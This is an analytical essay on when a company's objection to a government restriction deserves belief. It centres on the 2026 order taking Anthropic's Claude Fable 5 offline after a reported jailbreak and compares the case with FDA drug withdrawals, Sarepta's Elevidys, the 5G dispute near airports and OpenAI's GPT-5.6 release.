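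A good result is stronger evidence when the company named the measure before the dispute. Suppose a company can wait until an order arrives and then choose among five measures: the number of flaws found, their severity, the attempts needed, the skill required and the comparison with rivals. If each measure independently has a 20% chance of favouring a company that is wrong, such a company has a 67% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.8⁵). A good result on a measure chosen this way raises the chance that the company is right from 34% to 43% at most. If the company had named the measure beforehand, a good result on a neutral test with the same 20% error rate would raise that chance to about 70%.

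### What makes a commitment binding

A binding commitment has to be precise enough that people can tell when it has been broken. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". Nobody could use that condition to show that Anthropic released Fable 5 too early, because it gave no number for "reliably".

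A commitment also needs someone other than the company to judge whether it has been met. In June, Anthropic itself decided that it had met its April condition. Its evidence may have been good, but a company under commercial pressure will tend to find that it has met its own conditions.

Breaking the commitment has to cost the company something, such as a fine, a forfeited deposit or the loss of customers who relied on it, and the company must not be able to escape that cost by rewriting the commitment. In the earlier example, where a company forfeits its stake if reviewers find against it, any stake above 25 deterred companies that were wrong. If a company stakes 100 but can cancel the promise for a loss of goodwill worth 10, its effective stake is only 10, so it would still object even if it were wrong.

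Even if a commitment fails on all these points, outsiders can still learn from it what the company once thought reasonable. A company that drops a standard just when the standard starts to constrain it also gives outsiders a reason to doubt its next one.

### Avastin and Makena

Drug regulators have tested commitments of this kind for decades. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on early evidence, provided that it runs another trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial fails, the agency can withdraw the approval. Two companies contested withdrawals at public hearings, and both lost.

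The FDA granted accelerated approval to Genentech's Avastin for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, although its outside advisers had voted 5–4 against it. In a trial of 722 patients, the median time before the cancer worsened or the patient died was 11.3 months for women who took Avastin with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, compared with 5.8 months for those who took paclitaxel alone. The women who took Avastin did not live significantly longer. Genentech and the FDA agreed that two further trials, which paired Avastin mostly with other chemotherapy drugs, would serve as confirmation.

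Those trials showed that the drug delayed the cancer's progression by roughly one to three months, again with no gain in survival. Advisers voted 12–1 in July 2010 to remove the breast cancer use, and the FDA proposed doing so that December. After a two-day hearing in June 2011, a panel voted 6–0 against Genentech on every question. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval on 18 November 2011, citing risks that included severe high blood pressure, bleeding and perforated organs.

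Genentech had a serious case. Both trials had met their stated goal, a statistically significant delay, so the company could say it had done what it promised. FDA staff answered that the delay had to be long enough to matter to patients, but nobody had set a minimum length in 2008. Genentech also argued that Avastin might work best with paclitaxel, a combination European regulators had kept on the market. It offered to run a new trial with paclitaxel while the drug stayed approved, and to look for a blood marker that would identify the patients who benefited most.

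Genentech's parent company, Roche, later ran that trial. Adding Avastin to paclitaxel delayed the disease's progression by about two months (11.0 months against 8.8), and the marker did not identify the patients who gained more. Genentech was right that the drug had some effect, but the trial did not reproduce the 5.5-month gain behind the original approval.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in February 2011. In a trial of 463 women who had already had one premature baby, 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. In that trial, 11.0% of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on the placebo, and the babies in the drug group were no healthier.

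The FDA's advisers voted 9–7 for withdrawal that October, and the agency proposed it a year later. Covis, which had just bought the drug's maker, asked for a hearing. Its best argument was that the second trial had tested the wrong women. Most of them lived outside the United States, many in Russia and Ukraine, and only 22% of the placebo group gave birth before 37 weeks, so there were far fewer premature births to prevent. High-risk American women had been hard to recruit because their doctors could already prescribe Makena. Covis wanted to keep selling the drug to high-risk patients during another trial. FDA staff replied that the higher-risk women in the second trial had not benefited either. A panel voted 14–1 against Covis in October 2022. The company offered in March 2023 to wind the product down, but the FDA withdrew it immediately on 6 April.

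Each company had agreed to a test, or had bought a drug whose maker had agreed to one, and then argued that it was the wrong test. An outsider should give that argument less weight, because a company whose drug did not work would make it too. It still deserves some, since Makena's trial did enrol women at lower risk, and seven of the sixteen advisers in 2019 would have let sales continue while the company ran another trial. A commitment that named the patients and the smallest worthwhile benefit beforehand would have left much less to argue about.

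The agreements also left the companies free to keep selling their drugs while they contested withdrawal. The dispute lasted 11 months from the proposed withdrawal for Avastin and 30 months for Makena, so contesting was profitable whether or not the drug worked. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and shortened the withdrawal procedure.

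### What Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5

Before its own dispute began, Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Three days later, Anthropic cited this warning in its objection.

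The prediction helps the company on one point, because officials could not fairly treat a bypass alone as proof that Anthropic had misled them. The announcement discussed universal jailbreaks and mentioned lesser ones only in a footnote, but a developer that cannot rule out the worst kind cannot rule out milder ones either.

The warning is weak evidence that this bypass was harmless. A developer with weak safeguards would also have good reason to publish it, since a warning is easy to issue and gives the developer an excuse for later failures. Anthropic also did not say at launch what kind of jailbreak would lead it to withdraw the model, which was the question at issue three days later.

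The company's stated aim also shifted slightly. On 9 June it wanted the remaining jailbreaks to be slow and costly, and on 12 June it wanted them to be either narrow or very expensive. Amazon's researchers had a bypass by the second day after launch, so their technique fits the second description better. The change was probably innocent, because the 9 June sentence followed a discussion of universal jailbreaks only, but a fixed definition would have removed the doubt.

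Anthropic also left out an unfavourable detail on 12 June, when it wrote only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. At launch it had disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Both statements were true, but an official judging the strength of Fable's safeguards would have wanted to know about that progress.

Anthropic gave better evidence of good faith at launch, when it began storing all customer traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks. It later said this change had caused real problems with customers. A company that did not intend to look for jailbreaks would have had little reason to annoy its customers this way.

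### Amodei's call for a power to block models

On 10 June, two days before the order, Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on AI law. He compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that officials should block or reverse a release that failed high safety standards. This power would cover four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Officials would use it after a third-party assessment, and the law would need protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

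Critics soon compared this with Anthropic's objection, and Sacks did the same with the company's earlier lobbying over Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) said that Amodei had been calling for something close to what he got. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it amusing that the order resembled what many safety advocates had long wanted, but described it as "the worst version" of licensing, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

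Anthropic answered that it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Outsiders can check this answer against the detailed proposals the company published before the order. The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay offers lawmakers a menu of powers and limits, which compare with the June order as follows.

| Anthropic's proposal | The June order |
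|---|---|
| Covers hacking, among four dangers | Concerned hacking |
| Officials act when a published assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, or when the testing was inadequate | Officials relied on Amazon's private report and tests that they did not publish |
| In an emergency, a provisional order that lapses unless a court upholds it | An immediate order with no end date |
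| Equal treatment of equally capable models | Applied to one company |
| Fast review by a judge | An appeal to the department that issued the order, and few grounds for going to court |

The order fails most of these tests, so the objection to the process is consistent with what Anthropic had asked for. Rozenshtein likewise doubts that a "standardless export letter" was what Amodei had in mind. Anthropic's framework would allow recalls in extreme cases, letting officials restrict a model already on sale. Anthropic had also gone further than OpenAI. Under OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

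A better version of the charge draws on Amodei's essay, which is largely a complaint that Congress takes years to act while models improve in months. No statute of the kind he wanted existed on 12 June or would exist soon. If officials had to wait for one, nobody could have stopped a dangerous model in the meantime. Anthropic could have answered this by offering to follow its own framework voluntarily, for instance by naming an outside evaluator and promising to keep Fable 5 offline if the evaluator found a serious risk. Its statement that evening contains no such offer.

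Anthropic published the essay before the order, so it did not invent its demand for due process afterwards. It may still have had a particular fight in mind, because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company months earlier and a clause about political favouritism was already in its interest.

Some of Anthropic's positions changed within months. In June the company opposed overriding state AI laws unless Congress passed a regime at least as strong as its own proposal. The draft bill that Politico published in October would have overridden some state laws in exchange for weaker rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law. A later official could reasonably ask which proposal the company expects to be held to.

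### What the developers' safety frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains no promise about contested restrictions, though a safety framework seems the natural place for one. The company wrote there that it would use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned, and none of its five listed changes concerns the order. It was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

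The policy would have been little use in June anyway, because none of its capability thresholds covers hacking. They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Yet that same month, Anthropic was asking Congress to regulate hacking as one of four catastrophic risks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both include thresholds for hacking capabilities. A developer using either could have argued about whether its model had crossed a published threshold. But neither framework commits the company to act in a particular way if a government restricts a model. Each company also decides whether it has met its own requirements, and can change them.

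All three developers have made some promises depend on what their rivals do. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it said so publicly and kept overall risk from rising much. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic went furthest, and its record is the easiest to follow because it publishes a log of changes.

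| Version | Main change | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause development if adequate safeguards are not ready in time | The original promise |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Evaluations at least every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Unconditional pause dropped; regular risk reports added | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
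| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance; the company must disclose redactions | Mixed |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic activated the security standard. The company argued that the dangers at that level did not require protection against such insiders. That may be right, but a binding commitment should prevent a company from narrowing a requirement just before it applies.

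The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the 2024 version, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained the risk.

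Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company could not meet the hardest requirements alone. It also argued that the world might become less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member's objection to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want to get loose. The board member was therefore rejecting what makes a commitment credible to outsiders, which is that it still binds the developer when the developer wants to abandon it.

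Critics disagree about how bad this was. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. A participant in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that employees never described the old promise as conditional on rivals making similar ones. In its defence, Anthropic had reserved the right, in a footnote to the 2024 policy, to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. It also published its reasons and never claimed the policy was final.

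Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which can object but cannot veto them. A new version may take effect on the day the company publishes it. Amendments are therefore on the public record, but the process does little to prevent them.

The law has begun to require some of these commitments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify material changes within 30 days. It also prohibits materially false statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic addresses these requirements in a separate compliance document, so its scaling policy remains mostly voluntary.

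### Whether developers keep their promises

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, based on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The method gives no credit for commitments kept in secret, so it underrates confidential security work. But an official or judge deciding whether to trust a company sees the same public record.

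Later that year, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure how good the commitments are, not whether companies kept them.

Two cases show how vague wording protects a company. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its safety documentation weeks later. British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking a commitment it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which Google denied. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant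 the requirement for models that could also act independently over long periods. Both companies may have been sincere, but each was interpreting its own promise after it had released the model.

Anthropic has kept several specific promises. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks nearly three months before its target date. The goal included a deadline and a comparison with human bug hunters, but it covered only biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself. In 2024 Anthropic also reported its own lapses, including an evaluation that was three days late. It then doubled the permitted interval between evaluations to six months. That was sensible if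 rushing makes tests worse, but it also shows how a company that writes its own rules can fix a breach by changing the rule.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). No rule required the pause, and it costs the company sales, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement would be. But Anthropic can also end the pause without anyone else's agreement.

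### A commitment on contesting restrictions

A developer could publish something like this before its next launch:

1. If a government restricts one of our models because of a jailbreak, we will within 48 hours give the technique and the model, as it stood that day, to a reviewer from a list agreed with the government each January.
2. The reviewer will choose 50 software flaws that the three best public models each miss in ten attempts, and will try the technique on all of them.
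3. If the jailbroken model finds more than three, we will withdraw our objection and keep the model off sale until the reviewer confirms a fix, even if the government relents sooner.
4. The reviewer will publish the count within 14 days, whatever it is.
5. We will deposit one month's revenue from the model, which goes to a fund for independent testing if we lose.
6. Changes to this commitment take effect after 90 days and never apply to a dispute already under way.

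Under this threshold, the company passes 98% of the time if the technique gives an attacker a 2% chance of finding each hard flaw, and less than 1% of the time if the chance is 20%. A 10% chance is harder to catch, since the company would still pass about a quarter of the time. Testing 100 flaws and allowing no more than six would cut that to about 12%.

A deposit of one month's revenue is too small. If lifting a restriction is worth six months' revenue to the company, the deposit is about 17 units on the earlier scale of 100, below the 25 needed to deter a company that is wrong. Three months' revenue would be enough.

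Item 2 is hard to carry out because testers must know about flaws that no public model can find. They could plant new flaws or use unpublished ones found by human experts or the unrestricted Mythos 5. Using flaws that Mythos found would also let them measure how much of its skill the technique released. They would have to keep the set of flaws secret from the company, which could otherwise train its classifiers on it.

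If Anthropic had made this commitment in May, a reviewer could have published a count by 26 June. A count of zero or one would have given outsiders a reason to believe the company without relying on its choice of comparisons, while a count of 20 would have obliged it to drop its public objection. Commerce would have had to let the reviewer use the model, and to license any foreign nationals on the testing team. Outsiders would also have learned something if Commerce had refused a licence.

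Officials could still have ignored the result, because a developer's promise cannot bind the government. The test also measures only what a jailbreak unlocks, so even a count of zero would not have addressed the suspicion about China.

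## Complying, negotiating or refusing while the dispute runs

Without a commitment like that, outsiders have to judge a company by what it does after officials object to its product. The company can comply while objecting in public, offer a narrower measure, refuse while the restriction is only a request, sue, or comply and keep quiet. Companies often switch between these responses. In 2025 the drug maker Sarepta went from refusing to complying in three days, and in 2022 AT&T and Verizon did the same in one day.

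### What each response costs and reveals

| Response | What outsiders learn | Harm that continues if the company is wrong | What the company loses if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply and object | Slightly more than from an objection alone, because the company no longer profits from delay | None from the restricted product | Sales until officials relent |
| Offer a narrower measure | Where the company thinks the danger lies | Whatever the measure misses | Part of its sales |
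| Refuse a request | Little, because refusing pays whether or not the company is right | All of it, until officials issue an order | Officials' goodwill, and perhaps more sales if a harsh order follows |
| Sue | The evidence and arguments that both sides file | None, unless a judge suspends the order | Legal costs, and sales while the case runs |
| Comply in silence | Almost nothing | None | Sales, and any chance of public support |

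A company that offers a narrower measure gives outsiders something specific to check. If it offers to stop selling to one group of customers, it reveals which group it thinks is at risk, and officials can compare that with their own evidence. But a company that is wrong about the risk may make the same offer, since it would keep most of its sales.

Refusing a request puts the public at risk if the company is wrong, but it also benefits the public by forcing officials to either drop the matter or issue an order that others can read and challenge.

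Silence is weaker evidence that a restriction is sound when companies are afraid to object. In the earlier example, silence lowered the chance that a restriction was mistaken from 30% to about 10%, because nearly every company under a mistaken restriction objected. But one person familiar with the Anthropic dispute told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after it. If fear silences half of the companies under mistaken restrictions and 60% of those under sound ones, silence lowers the chance only to 26%, and an outsider can barely distinguish a company that accepts a restriction from one that is afraid to contest it.

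### Sarepta and Elevidys, July 2025

Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that affects mainly boys. It uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of a muscle protein that patients lack. By 2025 the FDA had fully approved it for patients who could walk and had given it accelerated approval for those who could not.

Two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta for muscular dystrophy. The first death became public in March 2025 and the second in June. Sarepta then stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who could not walk and convened an expert panel to consider whether stronger immune-suppressing drugs would protect them. A third patient, a 51-year-old man, also died of liver failure after receiving a different Sarepta gene therapy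 in a trial for another form of muscular dystrophy.

On Friday 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and announced that "the company refused to do so". The agency reasoned that the trial product used the same type of virus as Elevidys. Sarepta (2025) replied that evening that the trial product had a different dose and manufacturing process, that the data showed no new or changed safety signals in patients who could walk, and that it would keep supplying those patients.

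Sarepta's argument was specific, and all three deaths had been among patients who could not walk, but this did not rule out a serious risk to those who could. Sarepta told families the next day that almost 1,000 patients had received Elevidys. Even if all of them had been able to walk and none had died, that would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a risk of death above about 1 in 330. Families might reasonably accept such a risk for a child with a fatal disease, but they would want to know about it. They also had reason to wonder what else they had not heard, because Sarepta had announced a stronger warning label and 500 layoffs earlier that week without mentioning the third death, according to AP. The company had reported the death to the FDA on 3 July.

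Sarepta's shares fell more than 35% that Friday and closed at $14.07. The company published its refusal after the market closed, so investors were probably reacting to the third death and press reports that the FDA was about to act.

Sarepta gave way on Monday 21 July and agreed to pause all shipments from the close of business on Tuesday. In the company's announcement, its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said it "became obvious" that a productive relationship with the FDA required the pause. He did not say that the evidence had changed. The shares fell again on Tuesday. AP's *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* quotes an analyst, Ritu Baral, who thought defiance would have "irreparably damaged" that relationship and expected the pause to last three to six months.

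The pause lasted six days for patients who could walk. On Monday 28 July the FDA recommended that they resume treatment, but kept the hold for the rest. The death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil had become public only after the original request, and the agency had concluded that it was unrelated to Elevidys. BioSpace's *FDA Does 180 on Sarepta, Freeing DMD Gene Therapy for Ambulatory Patients* reports that the likely cause was a severe influenza infection, made worse by immune-suppressing drugs. Sarepta's shares rose about 18% that day to $13.86, just below their close on the day of the request, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

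The reversal brought the FDA to the position Sarepta had held on 18 July, but it is weak evidence that Sarepta was right. The agency did not discuss the three earlier deaths, and it described the patient community as "an important voice". Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* called the change scientifically puzzling and suggested that patients' opposition had played a part.

The decision of 14 November is better evidence, because the FDA made it after reviewing the available safety data. The agency kept Elevidys on sale for patients aged four and over who can walk, and removed the approval for those who cannot. It also added its most prominent type of warning, about fatal liver failure, and required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year, so it did not regard the risk as settled. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026), a patients' group, reports that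 Sarepta has since begun testing an added immune-suppressing drug, sirolimus, in about 25 patients who cannot walk. The company expects 12-week results in early 2027.

Sarepta's refusal gave it about four more days of shipments but led to a public dispute with its regulator. If it had paused on the Friday and published the same argument, patients who could walk would have waited perhaps four days longer for treatment. Sarepta could not have known the pause would be so short, and Baral's estimate suggests it had reason to fear one lasting months. But the treatment cannot be reversed after infusion, so any harm from those four days of shipments would have been permanent.

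### 5G near American airports, 2022

AT&T and Verizon had a better counter-offer and less reason to refuse a short delay. Their dispute was over radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground and which pilots need to land in poor visibility. Altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. Wireless carriers had paid about $80 billion for licences just below that range, in the C-band, at frequencies up to 3.98 gigahertz. The FAA feared that strong 5G signals there would make some altimeters give wrong readings.

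The carriers had some reason to feel ambushed. The FAA had asked for a postponement in 2020, before the auction, but the federal office that coordinates such disputes never put its letter in the telecoms regulator's public file, according to the FAA's *5G and Aviation Safety*. But Boeing and the pilots' union had been raising the problem since 2018.

AT&T and Verizon had already moved their 5G launch from 5 December 2021 to 5 January 2022. On New Year's Eve, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg and FAA head Steve Dickson asked for up to two more weeks, and for buffer zones around priority airports. Shepardson (2022), in *AT&T, Verizon CEOs reject U.S. request for 5G deployment delay*, reports that the two chief executives refused on 2 January and offered instead to keep 5G away from airports for six months. Urgent Communications' *Verizon, AT&T reject federal request to delay 5G on C-band*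 adds that the carriers would use the same technical limits as France, where American aircraft landed every day.

Anyone could check that comparison, and critics did so within a day. A telecoms regulator had cited nearly 40 countries with C-band service and no harmful interference. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2022) replied that nearly all those countries used frequencies farther from the altimeters' band, much lower power, or zones without 5G. The carriers had offered such zones, but if the Democrats were right, the differences in frequency and power remained, and safe landings in Paris were weaker evidence about Chicago than the carriers implied.

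On Monday 3 January, the carriers accepted the delay they had refused a day earlier. They switched on 5G in 46 markets on 19 January, with limits around 50 airports that the FAA had chosen for their traffic, weather and location. During the two-week delay, the carriers gave the FAA the positions and power levels of their transmitters, and altimeter makers received data for their tests. The delay therefore produced evidence that neither side had been able to use when the carriers refused it.

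The temporary limits were hard to end. In mid-2022 the carriers agreed to keep 5G signals away from the affected runways until July 2023, according to AIN's *Airlines Clamor for Clarity on Altimeter Upgrades for 5G* (2022). AAAE's *FAA Provides Update on 5G C-Band Implementation and Altimeter Retrofit Deadline* reports that every company with C-band rights later agreed in writing to keep some limits until January 2028.

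Investigators found less interference than the FAA's warnings had suggested. By January 2023 pilots and others had filed 586 reports of possible interference, and the FAA had closed 90% of them as unrelated to 5G, according to NBAA (2023). But the FAA could not rule out 5G interference in about a quarter of the reports from areas known to have 5G, according to RCR Wireless. The data don't show whether the carriers' original plan was safe, because the carriers never carried it out and instead operated with limits around 50 airports.

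The lasting fix was to change the aircraft. In May 2023 the FAA required airliners to have altimeters that could tolerate the signals, and US airlines had upgraded their whole fleets by the end of September. According to FlightGlobal, even those altimeters cannot tolerate signals from the next band up, which the government is preparing to auction. This time the FAA and the telecoms regulator acted together before the sale. In July 2026 the FAA issued a rule requiring new altimeters, and the regulator decided to open the band.

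The wireless carriers turned out to be right that limits near runways could provide most of the protection needed. But they were wrong to refuse two weeks of testing, which would have cost them little compared with their $80 billion licences. A wrong refusal would also have hurt airlines and passengers more than the carriers. The FAA could not switch off a transmitter, but it could ban low-visibility landings near one, which would have led to cancelled flights.

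### Anthropic's three choices

Anthropic declined a request, obeyed an order, and then made a change that it considered unnecessary, all within three weeks.

Officials acted quickly, so the refusal exposed the public for only a short time. If the company's source is right about the 1 pm call on 12 June, Fable 5 stayed online for about nine hours after officials first demanded its removal. Someone close to the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and had shown a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic could fairly answer that officials had described no specific threat, and that a company which withdraws a product after an unexplained call can expect more such calls.

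Anthropic had a middle course, however. Sarepta and the carriers each paired their refusals with a narrower measure, but by Axios's and Anthropic's accounts, Anthropic offered officials only arguments. It could have offered to send all requests to review or repair code to its older Opus 4.8 model until it had blocked Amazon's technique. That would have annoyed programmers, but far less than losing Fable 5. Officials might have rejected the offer, especially if they were worried mainly about China. Outsiders would then have learned that the jailbreak was not the whole case.

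A voluntary pause might even have disrupted Anthropic less than the order did. Fable 5 would have gone offline either way, but the order also locked Anthropic's foreign staff out of the models for two weeks, while a pause would have let them keep working, including on the fix.

When ordered to cut off foreign users, Anthropic cut off Americans too, which the letter did not require. The company could not tell who was foreign and faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong, though a cynic might say that the wider cutoff gave every American customer a grievance against the government. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality, presumably so that it could cut off only foreign users if it received another such order.

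Anthropic took longer to publish its evidence than to carry out the shutdown. Its statement of 12 June promised more details "over the next 24 hours", but it published the list of models it had tested only on the day the controls ended. Companies often say little in public while they negotiate, since officials dislike public rebuttals from a company they are negotiating with. So for 18 days, outsiders had to form their views without the company's best evidence.

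The new classifier was the narrower measure, and it came late. Anthropic first argued that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, then introduced the classifier with the words "even so". Outsiders can learn little from this concession about how dangerous the jailbreak was, but it shows that a request to block the technique, if officials made one on 12 June, could be met.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

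OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 before launching it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners, and would approve them "customer by customer". This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies.

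In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It called the limits a short-term step towards a broad release "in the coming weeks". The administration approved a full launch, and the models went on public sale on 9 July, so the limits lasted 13 days. The Next Web (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but does not list them.

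OpenAI objected to the procedure and did not dispute the danger. It said that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, fell short of the critical threshold for hacking in OpenAI's own safety framework. It also said that tests could not capture every way people might use the model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Outsiders could judge OpenAI's objection to the procedure without learning anything about whether GPT-5.6 was safe.

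OpenAI could also have made a technical objection. The limits covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Terra, which OpenAI described as about as capable overall as GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. It could have used Anthropic's argument about capability gain to ask officials to allow Terra's release and limit only Sol. But OpenAI reported strong gains in hacking ability for all three versions, which would have weakened that argument.

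| | Anthropic, Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| First response | Declined to withdraw it | Accepted a limited release |
| Public objection | The danger was minor and the process unfair | The process should not become normal |
| Who could use it meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
| Time until general release | 19 days | 13 days |
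| Known concession | A new classifier and promises of early access | "Many changes", unspecified |

The table does not prove that cooperation works better, although 18 days under controls is much shorter than MetLife's 15 months in court, and HSF Kramer, writing about Anthropic, suggests that negotiation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. Anthropic and OpenAI were in different positions. Customers already had Anthropic's product, Amazon had reported a jailbreak, and Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon. OpenAI had none of these problems with this model. It also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before, so its cooperation was partly a result of the order against Anthropic.

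### Does complying first make an objection more believable?

Complying first makes a company's objection more credible, because once it has stopped selling, it cannot be objecting just to keep selling for longer. How much this helps depends on whether the company had a choice and how soon someone will rule on the dispute.

Suppose a product earns 10 units a month and has two years of sales ahead of it. Officials ask the company to stop selling it but cannot force a stop until a hearing a year away. The company can keep selling until then, or pause at once and wait for the ruling. The ruling will clear 90% of companies that are right and 20% of those that are wrong. A company that loses can no longer sell the product.

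| Expected earnings | Keeps selling until the hearing | Pauses, with a ruling after one month | Pauses, with a ruling after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that is right | 228 | 207 | 108 |
| Company that is wrong | 144 | 46 | 24 |

If a ruling comes within a month, a company that is right loses 21 units by pausing and one that is wrong loses 98, so only the company that is right would pause for a modest gain in trust. If the ruling takes a year, both lose 120, and outsiders learn nothing from a pause. A voluntary pause therefore shows outsiders that a company is right only if the company also accepts a quick test. Sarepta's pause included no such test, and a voluntary pause by Anthropic on 12 June would have told outsiders little unless the company had named a tester and a date.

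Most compliance is compulsory, as Anthropic's was, and so proves nothing by itself, but a company's protest may still carry a little more weight after it has complied. In the earlier example, 80% of companies that were wrong objected. If some of them object mainly to buy time, and only 60% would object once an order is in force, an objection raises the chance that the restriction is mistaken from 30% to 40%, rather than to 34%. The 60% is a guess, and the gain would be smaller for a company like Anthropic, which stood to lose a great deal of revenue while the order lasted.

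A company can obey an order without losing its right to a ruling, as MetLife did when it remained under supervision throughout its case. It may lose that right by obeying a request, since courts usually review only final decisions. A company that wants a ruling can ask for the request in writing and state that it is complying under protest. Even then, it will usually get no judgment if officials relent, as happened to Anthropic's customer Legion.

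The most serious objection to complying is that officials who get their way easily will ask again. Less than two weeks after Anthropic shut down Fable 5, the government was approving OpenAI's customers one by one. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Representative Trahan's complaint about the arrangement: "No law. No process. No oversight." The secret framework officials finished in August falls short of the repeatable process OpenAI had said it was working towards.

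Anthropic's compliance probably did not cause this. The executive order on early government testing predated the shutdown, and officials had not found Anthropic easy to deal with, since it refused their first request. That refusal did not deter them. If anything, officials learned in June that a letter could take a leading model offline in an evening, and they would have learned this no matter how politely Anthropic complied.

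The 5G case is better evidence that concessions last. The carriers agreed to six months of limits, then to another year, and then to some limits until 2028. They had good reason each time, because airlines needed time to replace their altimeters, but nothing in the first agreement forced the airlines to hurry. A developer that agrees to a pause could ask for an end date, and for written reasons if officials want to extend the pause. With an end date, outsiders would also know when to expect the evidence.

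## Reputational costs of objecting

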